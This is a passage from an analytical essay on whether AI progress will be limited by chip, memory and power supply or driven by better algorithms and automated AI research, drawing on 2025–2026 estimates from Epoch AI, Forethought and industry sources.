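To keep up fourfold growth after that, the world's total compute would have to grow as fast. AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to rise about threefold annually. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of gross world product. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, threefold growth would take it to $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth is possible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy. If fourfold growth ends, Epoch AI does not expect a "wall",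 since the stock of chips would keep growing and researchers could keep training new models.

### Larger expansions take longer

Chip production takes time to grow, and Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the delay gets longer as the investment gets larger. Because investors are unsure of the returns, Epoch AI expects them to pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, wait to see what the resulting products earn, and then decide about the next one. If they were certain, they might pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Each round therefore lasts at least as long as it takes to get the chips running and a product on sale.

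A small developer can rent chips almost immediately, but a very large one has to wait for somebody to build things.

| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
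| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

From the top of the table to the bottom, investment rises ten-thousandfold and lead time grows by four or five years, so Epoch AI assumes that each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had at least $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. If this grew by a factor of 2.2 each year, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI estimates that it would have one around 2035.

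Most of that five-year difference comes from letting delays accumulate over successive rounds of investment. A single delay of one year per tenfold increase would add less than two years. Epoch AI also says the true increase might be four months per tenfold "instead of 8 months", which doesn't match its own rule of a year. The date of 2035 is therefore much less certain than the claim that factories take longer to arrange than rented servers.

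The assumed growth of 2.2 times a year was already too low by 2026. Epoch AI derived it from OpenAI's spending on compute, which was about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. Another year at that rate would have brought spending to about $29 billion. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a court that the company expected to spend $50 billion in 2026 (The Standard, *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*, 2026). In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was growing 3 times a year at OpenAI and 4 times at Anthropic. Spending that tripled each year from $15 billion would reach a trillion dollars in 2029 if nothing slowed it.

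OpenAI seems to expect its growth to slow. A source told Reuters in February 2026 that the company was aiming to spend roughly $600 billion on compute through 2030. If that total starts with the $50 billion for 2026, spending can grow by only about 45 percent a year, whereas tripling every year would use up the total in 2028. The target could reflect caution about revenue as much as slow construction, and OpenAI may have raised it since.

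Investors have been less cautious than Epoch AI expected in 2025, committing to new rounds of building before earlier ones paid off. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders later provided nearly all of that sum. They accepted the company's promise of future lease payments, with Broadcom and Google agreeing to cover part of any loss. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the frontier. Anthropic is also shortening lead times by using five sites at once, most of them from developers that already had land and power connections, rather than waiting for one company to prepare them all.

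Money could still become the limit later. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the largest cloud companies were on course to be spending more on capital projects by the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. Companies in that position need to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to spend more.

Later evidence has supported the claim about physical delays better than the claim about investors. In August 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling in the next year, but that the company expected growth of about 70 percent because its suppliers could not make enough. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, put the unmet demand at more than $100 billion and found that some buyers were waiting as long as a year for delivery, twice what Epoch AI had assumed for purchased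 chips. Nvidia would have little reason to tell its shareholders to expect lower sales if it could fill more orders, although it does benefit when customers believe that its products are scarce. Kress mainly blamed the supply of memory chips, which is one of several bottlenecks in the supply chain.

### Better methods can increase the demand for chips

A more efficient method would relieve the shortage if people wanted a fixed amount of AI. Many commentators reasoned this way early in 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, and predicted that AI companies would buy fewer chips. Others, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expected the opposite. They cited the Jevons effect, in which more efficient use of a resource makes it cheaper to use and so raises total consumption.

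Epoch AI agreed with Nadella's conclusion but thought the analogy was weak. Using water more efficiently often raises total consumption, but in modern energy markets the extra demand usually falls short of the savings. Drivers with more efficient cars, for example, mostly just spend less on fuel. No economic law determines which of these cases AI will resemble.

Whether better algorithms raise or lower the demand for chips depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods and services, which measures how readily buyers switch from one to the other when relative prices change. Suppose a new method halves both the compute needed for a given amount of AI work and its price. If the elasticity is 1.5, buyers want about 2.8 times as much AI relative to everything else. Each unit needs half the compute, so the demand for chips rises by 41 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, buyers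 want only 1.4 times as much, and the demand for chips falls by 29 percent. At exactly 1, the demand for chips stays the same.

Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect a number above 1. Better methods raise the performance a developer can expect from a very large training run, which makes the run a better investment. Cheaper AI can also take over work that people do now, and the market for work is large. Wages are about 60 percent of US economic output, while spending on all computing hardware is about 0.6 percent.

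Some efficiency gains give the leading developer little reason to attempt a larger training run. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, mainly lets more developers reach an existing level of ability. By contrast, Epoch AI thought that DeepSeek's main innovations would improve performance even at unprecedented scales.

Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during a decade in which methods improved quickly, so greater efficiency does not always reduce spending. But efficiency may not have caused the increase, because companies might have spent just as much for other reasons, such as the success of ChatGPT.

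The history of ordinary computers supports both sides. Their price fell for decades while spending on them climbed from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent of US output in 2000. Then the share declined, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that the market had become saturated, much as a person with one phone has little use for a second. The same could happen if AI never got beyond the level of a good chatbot, and more efficient methods would then reduce the demand for chips. The forecast of permanent scarcity therefore depends on AI continuing to become useful for new kinds of work.

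So far, chip supply has set the pace. In the first half of 2026, much of the new demand came from coding agents, which work on a task for minutes or hours and use far more compute than a conversation. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says that a software engineer running several agents can use more compute in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. It also cites the analyst Anton Leicht, who points out that efficiency makes last year's best model cheap but doesn't make the next one cheaper than its predecessor. Customers who want the best model available may therefore see their bills rise even as the price of any given level of ability falls.

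### Demand outran capacity in 2026

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, tried to measure how close the world was to running out of inference capacity. It estimated how many tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write) Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce per second if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model from China. These chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Emberson and Sevilla calculated the time needed for arithmetic and for moving data in and out of memory, then adjusted the results to match 111 real tests.

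How many tokens the chips could generate depends heavily on the length of the input. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could generate about 20 billion output tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input, typical of a coding agent, they could generate 6 billion, and with 128,000 only 500 million. Longer inputs require more computation, and the chips must also fetch the model's stored record of the input from memory for each new token.

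Emberson and Sevilla estimated demand from several rough indicators. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as the staff at Meta or Apple, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could supply this with short and medium inputs, but the upper figure is eight times what they could supply with the longest inputs. Estimated demand was within capacity in most of the cases considered.

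The growth rates are more worrying. Inference capacity was growing about 3.4 times a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers processed was growing about 10 times a year. At those rates, a tenfold surplus disappears in a little over two years. But the comparison probably overstates how fast demand for chips is rising, because part of the growth in tokens comes from small models that use less compute per token than Kimi K2.6. Inference has also become more efficient. Even so, the 4.6-fold growth in capacity for running agents that Epoch AI reported in November is far below the tenfold growth in tokens.

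By the spring of 2026, customers and developers were noticing a shortage of compute. Anthropic cut its users' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that several laboratories said they feared they had spent too little on compute. Some had underestimated demand, and others had failed to secure enough chips, power or data center space. A few months earlier, investors had worried that AI companies were building too much.

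Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Even the H100, by then four years old, became more expensive to rent after a long decline, although owners had expected to be replacing such chips with newer ones. Sutton's argument depends on computation getting cheaper, but developers who rented chips were paying more for it.

### Whether a shortage slows research or only sales

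Most of these signs concern customers. A developer that rations compute for its users may still give its researchers every chip they ask for, so a shortage of inference capacity could slow sales without slowing progress. OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, to free compute for other work. Albergotti thinks such pressure could even help innovation by forcing companies to choose their best projects.

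The reply has some force because inference uses so many chips. Suppose a developer divides its compute evenly between research and inference, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, and its total compute grows 2.5-fold in a year instead of the planned fourfold. It can still quadruple its research compute by raising research's share from 50 to 80 percent. Inference would then get the same amount of compute as the year before, even if demand had grown several times over. Quadrupling research compute again in the second year would take more chips than the company had.

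Diverting chips from customers also puts revenue at risk. Higher prices can make up for some lost sales, since the customers who value AI most will pay more for what remains. But Anthropic has committed to five years of lease payments on more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, and its customers can switch to OpenAI if it rations them too severely. A developer can protect its research for a year or so by diverting chips, but then it needs more chips or methods that use its existing ones more efficiently.

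## The case that better methods can outrun chip supply

People who think better methods can make up for a shortage of chips usually begin with how wasteful today's models are. A child learns to speak, read and reason from a tiny fraction of the text a language model needs, using a brain that runs on about 20 watts. OpenAI's data centers had enough power capacity at the end of 2025 to run 95 million brains. Algorithms that closed even a small part of these gaps could match the benefit of several years of growth in chip supply. They could also take effect much sooner than a new chip factory, because they run on chips developers already have.

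AI systems might also find better methods themselves. Progress could then speed up even if nobody built another chip, as long as each improvement enabled enough research to produce the next.

### How much less data people need

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimated that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. By his estimate, frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, or between 50,000 and a million times as many. Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the number of tokens it processes. A method that taught a model of the same size just as much from a tenth of the tokens would therefore need about a tenth of the compute.

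Models also need far more practice than people to learn a new skill. Patel points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill they want a model to have. A student may try a textbook problem once or twice, but a model in reinforcement learning may try it hundreds or thousands of times.

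Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps developers could close the gap by adding parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Patel used a standard scaling law to show that this would not be enough:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. When a developer splits compute well between model size and data, the last two terms are about equal. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could double without raising the loss. If β is about 0.3, doubling that term means dividing D by 2^(1/0.3), or about 10. This tenfold reduction in data is far smaller than the gap between models and people, so Patel concludes that people must be on a different curve.

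The 2026 essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that such comparisons measure the wrong thing. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent many years learning how objects move and how other people behave, but the network in the comparison often starts from random numbers. In a 2018 experiment cited in the essay, Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't tell what they were for. Players took more than 20 minutes to finish this version, compared with less than two minutes for the original.

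Children also see, hear and touch things all day, and by the essay's estimate, this sensory data could match or exceed a frontier model's training data. Patel replies that blind and deaf people miss much of it yet are just as intelligent. He also doubts that evolution stored a trained network in our genes, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes and frontier models take up terabytes. Evolution may instead have found a better learning procedure. If so, researchers might find one too, and it would be the kind of general method that Sutton recommends.

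For a developer short of chips, the most important point in the essay is that learning from less data often takes more compute. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system, beat a human baseline on average across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play. It built a model of each game and used it to plan moves and relearn from old experience, all of which takes extra compute. Another method generated new documents from pairs of related ones in its training data. It achieved up to 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought, but it also needed extra compute.

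Some methods save both data and compute. Lee and colleagues (2026) briefly trained a model on patterns from simple grid simulations before giving it any text, and it then learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. According to the essay, such easy gains will probably become rarer. A 50,000-fold gap in data therefore doesn't guarantee a similar saving in compute.

The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that no existing algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after a childhood's worth of varied experience. The essay's author agreed that a few ideas were missing but expected them to require more compute. Byrnes thinks a single gaming processor could eventually be enough to train and run a human-level AI. He bases this forecast mainly on estimates of how much calculation the brain performs, and less on its use of data. The brain's low power consumption is weaker evidence about software,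 because neurons may be more efficient than transistors.

All this makes it likely that much better learning methods exist, but it doesn't show that anyone is close to finding them. Patel himself thinks models have made little clear progress in recent years at learning from less data, and have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data.

### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet and OpenAI's former chief scientist, thinks researchers can find a better way for machines to learn. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that AI had gone through an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. During the age of scaling, companies could improve their models at low risk by adding compute and data to a known recipe. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything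 and expected a new age of research, "just with big computers".

Sutskever takes human learning as proof that machines could learn much better. He argues that people are good at learning mathematics and programming, even though both are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He grants that evolution may explain why people see and move so well. He also says neurons might do more calculation than researchers think, which would make human learning harder to copy.

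Three days after the interview appeared, Sutskever clarified that he expected current methods to keep improving with scale but still lack something important, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). His claim is therefore compatible with the evidence that compute has driven recent progress at the frontier.

Sutskever also argued that breakthroughs have needed surprisingly little compute. AlexNet used two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he compared to about two of today's. But he agreed with Patel that the transformer became the standard design only after researchers had tested it at larger and larger scales.

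Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that Patel said OpenAI was spending on experiments each year. Sutskever thought $3 billion was enough to prove a different idea, since larger companies divide their compute among many projects and products. He declined to describe the idea, so outsiders can judge it by little besides his record.

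### AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

Human researchers may be slow to find better learning methods, but AI could soon give them a great deal of help. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known version of this argument in a 2025 report for the research organization Forethought. They start from the point when AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers. Better software would then let the same chips run more of these automated researchers, or more capable ones, which would improve the software further. If this loop accelerates progress while the stock of chips stays fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

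Each improvement is likely to be harder to find than the last, so the loop could also slow down. The outcome depends on the returns parameter, r. Every time cumulative research effort doubles, the efficiency of the software rises by a factor of 2^r. If Q is all the research done so far and S is software efficiency, then in suitable units

S = Q^r

On a fixed stock of chips, the number of automated researchers is proportional to S, so research accumulates at the rate

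dQ/dt = S = Q^r

To double Q, the researchers must do as much work as everyone before them combined. Each doubling therefore takes twice as much work as the previous one, but the workforce has meanwhile grown by a factor of 2^r. The time required changes by a factor of

2 / 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

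If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, and if r is 0.8, each takes 15 percent more.

| Doublings of cumulative research | Total time, r = 1.2 | Software efficiency, r = 1.2 | Total time, r = 0.8 | Software efficiency, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 2.3× | 12 months | 1.7× |
| 2 | 22 months | 5.3× | 26 months | 3.0× |
| 3 | 32 months | 12× | 42 months | 5.3× |
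| 5 | 46 months | 64× | 81 months | 16× |
| 10 | 70 months | about 4,100× | 242 months | 256× |

The two runs look similar for the first two years, but the tenth doubling takes only about three months in the faster run and three and a half years in the slower one. When r is below 1, software still improves a great deal without more chips, but ever more slowly.

Taken literally, the equation for r = 1.2 gives infinite efficiency after 93 months. This cannot happen, since any task needs some minimum of calculation. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore limits how far software can improve. Its model also includes diminishing returns to adding more researchers at once.

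*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the time needed for one trip around the loop, which it calls the generation time, is pivotal. The equation above assumes that every discovery immediately increases the workforce. In practice, a developer may have to train a new model first. If that always takes at least a few months, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite at a fixed date.

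### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research inputs have grown. If both grow at steady rates, r is the logarithmic growth rate of software divided by that of research inputs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year (0.86 in natural logarithms) and that the efficiency of AI on a given task has risen about 2.5-fold a year (0.92). So r is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, barely above the threshold.

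Tadepalli compares this with estimates by Eth and Davidson, by Davidson and Houlden, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and by Ege Erdil and colleagues. Several of these estimates come from older fields of AI, which have longer records.

| Estimate | Field or method | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
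| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is entirely above 1. Chess is the least encouraging case, and also the field where researchers can best measure both software and hardware.

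r rises in proportion to the rate of software progress. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, software has to improve 2.4-fold a year for r to equal 1. The low end of Epoch AI's range for software progress, 2-fold a year, would give an r of 0.8, and its best guess of 10-fold would give 2.7. These figures measure savings in training compute, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on the compute needed to run them. Counting experimental compute as an input alongside staff makes input growth faster, which lowers Tadepalli's central estimate of r from 1.07 to 0.8.

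### Efficiency gains that AI has already found

Parts of the loop already work. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and test changes to code, had found a faster way to divide up a large matrix multiplication. This made one routine in the training of Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster and cut total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so the system slightly sped up the training of its own successors.

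A developer would need about 110 savings of 1 percent in a year to triple its training efficiency. The 1 percent is small partly because the routine that AlphaEvolve sped up accounted for only about a twentieth of training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a widely used component of transformers, by as much as 32.5 percent. Google DeepMind said AlphaEvolve reduced the time needed for such work from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

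Later users of AlphaEvolve have reported larger gains. Google Cloud says the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of its models, which is equivalent to about 70 successive savings of 1 percent in training time. Klarna's code may have been easier to improve than Gemini's, which Google's engineers already had strong reasons to optimize. Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 that AI was speeding up their research, but Tadepalli notes that each developer publishes different statistics and that nobody yet knows which ones help predict an explosion.

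None of these results measures r, which depends on how quickly further gains become harder to find. A doubling of speed could be the first of many gains, or a one-time gain from fixing a badly written program.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Using a single value of r means treating research effort as one quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, arguing that no number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks).

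Research tasks depend on one another in this model, so people doing the remaining tasks become the bottleneck. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how easily one task can replace another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.61), AI that could do half of all tasks would raise research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited compute. AI that could do 90 percent of tasks would raise it at most about 370-fold. Greater capability alone isn't enough either, because the same chips would spread the same amount of labor over more tasks. An explosion needs high enough returns on both capability and the amount of AI labor.

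Capability seems to be improving fast enough. Tadepalli based his estimate on tests by METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Since 2023 that length has doubled every 131 days. He attributes 46 percent of the growth to better software and calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. From this he estimates capability returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, where 1 is enough. The 60 percent figure relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, but even his lowest assumption about them would leave the central estimate at about 1.4.

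Efficiency, at 1.07, is the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of them. He warns against treating that figure as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. The outcome depended mainly on the rate of efficiency progress. When the simulations are ranked by that rate, an explosion occurred in 85 percent of the fastest fifth and none of the slowest fifth.

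His model leaves out AI that is better than any person at choosing what to investigate, which could speed up progress, and the compute needed for experiments, which could slow it down. In his model, AI also never takes over every research task. Eth and Davidson start from the point where it has, so they take that level of capability as given.

### Dividing research among many AI systems

Adding researchers helps only if they can do different things at the same time. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (July 2026), Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that the usual models include diminishing returns but wrongly assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell thinks there is a limit to how fast progress can go at any given moment.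 For example, no number of new engineers could double a factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements in order.

AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones to finish, and extra chips cannot shorten that wait. A million AI researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's work. Copies of one model tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

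Better tools for coordinating researchers can raise the ceiling, so the outcome depends on how fast those tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of researchers, an r above 1 still produces the explosion that Eth and Davidson describe. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automating research may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely, so an r above 1 is necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

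Trammell gives several reasons why AI systems might do better than human teams. New copies start with everything the original knows, and they can share code and records without years of training. Developers could make them think differently from one another. Each one could become more intelligent, which would speed up research without more researchers. He expects a large initial jump in how many can usefully work together, but not an unlimited one. He proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Hardly anyone has studied this, so his objection mainly makes an already uncertain forecast more uncertain.

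### Running out of human data

A shortage of suitable data could also slow automated research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that software progress reduces both the data and the compute needed for a given capability, so the loop doesn't require an ever larger supply of text. Researchers can also use the same data in many experiments.

Data quality is a more serious problem. Forethought thinks that much of the measured progress in algorithms may come from better data. So far, developers have improved data largely by filtering human writing, hiring experts and building exercises from existing software. Once AI is better than the best experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving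 it.

Another difficulty is that if AI invents a replacement for the transformer, it may be worse at working with the new design than with the old one. Today's models work well with the transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it, and no such material will exist for the replacement. AI could write the tutorials and examples itself, but that would take time and compute.

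Forethought argues that these problems would delay an explosion but not stop progress from accelerating. If every step takes 50 percent longer, each can still take less time than the one before. Forethought would be surprised if the delays more than doubled the total time. The argument depends on the burden staying about the same from one step to the next. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, a burden that grew by 15 percent with each doubling of research would cancel the acceleration. Models could become steadily harder to teach as their methods move further from anything people have written about, although better learning methods would make them easier to teach.

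Forethought is less confident about the period before the loop begins. There is plenty of data on programming but much less on how good researchers choose what to study. Skills models learn through reinforcement learning also still transfer poorly to other tasks. Developers may therefore have to record researchers at work or build exercises for most parts of the job, which could significantly delay the automation of AI research. If chips became scarce during that delay, progress would still depend largely on improvements that human researchers found.

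## How tight the limits on chips, memory and power are

The worse a chip shortage gets and the longer it lasts, the larger the gap that better algorithms have to fill. In 2026 manufacturers sold more computing power than ever and still could not fill their orders. Since 2024 the main bottleneck has moved from packaging to memory and increasingly to wafers, and by the end of the decade it may be the machines that print circuits on them. These shortages limit how fast companies can build. Physics also limits how much calculation a chip can do with a given amount of electricity, but that limit is much further off.

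### Making an AI chip

A chip factory makes processors on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, by adding and removing material in thousands of steps. Lithography machines mark out the circuits by shining light through a mask, which works like a stencil. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, says that a wafer of the advanced "3-nanometer" generation needs about 70 masks. Around 20 of them carry details so fine that they need EUV lithography, which uses extreme-ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and TSMC does about 90 percent of the world's advanced chipmaking. (Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a company that sells research on the chip industry. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him.)

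The processor also needs memory that can supply data quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) placed beside the processor. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make it. A stack of the current type, HBM4, has 2,048 connections that each carry about 10 billion bits a second, for a total of roughly 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory along the same length of chip edge would supply about a twentieth of that. But a wafer of HBM holds only a quarter to a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary memory.

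The last main step is advanced packaging, in which TSMC's CoWoS process joins the processor and the HBM stacks on a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. TSMC makes the processors about 16 weeks before a finished AI chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. A new order would therefore take around four months even with spare capacity at every step.

### How the bottleneck moved

Packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) were then using nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Packaging is much simpler than making processors, so TSMC could expand it quickly, and the shortage eased during 2025.

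Epoch AI also estimated what share of the world's supply of each component the four designers used in 2025. It worked backward from chip sales, using each chip's size, its memory and the proportion of parts that are faulty.

| Component | Makers | World supply for chips shipped in 2025 | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | Mostly TSMC | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
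| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |

Epoch AI infers that HBM and packaging were the main limits that year. The shares alone are weak evidence for this, because manufacturers make both almost exclusively for AI, so AI companies would take most of the supply even in a glut. There is better evidence of a shortage for HBM, since all three suppliers had effectively sold out and large customers reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines. For packaging, the four designers' estimated quarterly share fell to 80 to 85 percent after TSMC's expansion.

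Memory also became the most expensive part of an AI chip. The four designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, twice as much as the previous generation's H200.

Advanced wafers were easier to get because phones, PCs and network equipment used most of them, and AI companies could outbid the other buyers. But AI's 12 percent share would reach 96 percent after only three doublings. Dylan Patel argued in March that hardly any phone and PC capacity remained for AI to take over. That seems exaggerated, since he also expected smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 500 or 600 million in 2027 as memory prices rose, which would free a lot of capacity. His argument is stronger for the 3-nanometer generation, because Nvidia, Google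 and Amazon are all moving their newest chips to it at the same time.

In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips and server processors, brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue, and smartphones brought in 21 percent. On a call in October, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that the gap between supply and demand was still large. He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on capital projects in 2026 and to add three 3-nanometer factories. One, in Tainan, Taiwan, should begin production in the first half of 2028, Wallstreetcn reported from the same call.

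### Memory makers expect a shortage until 2030

When SK hynix announced its results on October 28, 2026, it said that it had effectively sold all the DRAM and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it would make through 2029, and that demand would exceed supply through 2030. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that customers were asking for more than twice the HBM the company could deliver.

"Effectively sold" includes amounts that SK hynix was still negotiating. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that signed long-term agreements cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Buyers who expect rationing sometimes ask for more than they need, so requests for twice the supply may overstate real demand. The signed contracts are more reliable evidence of demand because they usually run for five years and require deposits. Hsiao (2026), in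 *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business*, also reports an operating margin of 80 percent, which would be hard to sustain if customers could buy elsewhere.

Some customers have responded by using HBM stacks with 8 layers of memory chips instead of the 12 they had planned. The same number of memory chips then makes 50 percent more stacks, enough for more AI processors. SK hynix says that later memory chips will hold more data per layer, which makes up for much of the lost capacity. A memory shortage therefore doesn't reduce the number of AI chips in exact proportion, although each chip may have less memory.

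The shortage has a lot to do with memory makers building few new factories after they lost money in 2023, when prices were low. Dylan Patel says they began building only after prices had risen for some months, and he expects little new factory space before late 2027 or 2028. Until then, memory makers will have little room for more equipment, even if they have the money to buy it.

SK hynix is still wary of building too much. It plans to put up the shells of its new factories early, but to open the clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, in stages and install equipment as demand requires (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). This caution makes sense for a company that has lived through several gluts, but it means that the future limit on memory depends partly on how much financial risk SK hynix chooses to take. If customers sign longer contracts and pay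 larger deposits, it will have more reason to equip the clean rooms sooner.

### Growth in new chips and in the total stock

Despite these shortages, supply is growing quickly. Quarterly sales of computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the success of ChatGPT. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it was not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also be a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

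The total stock has grown faster than this. Epoch AI estimated, in data from January 2026, that it had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. During 2025 the stock tripled, while newly installed compute was 2.7 times that of 2024. The stock can grow faster than new installations because it started out small relative to the compute added each year. In the table below, the stock at the end of 2024 is 10 units, and new compute grows 2.5 times a year from 2026.

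| Year | New compute | Total at year's end | Growth in new compute | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 30 | 2.7× | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 50 | 80 | 2.5× | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 125 | 205 | 2.5× | 2.6× |
| 2028 | 313 | 518 | 2.5× | 2.5× |

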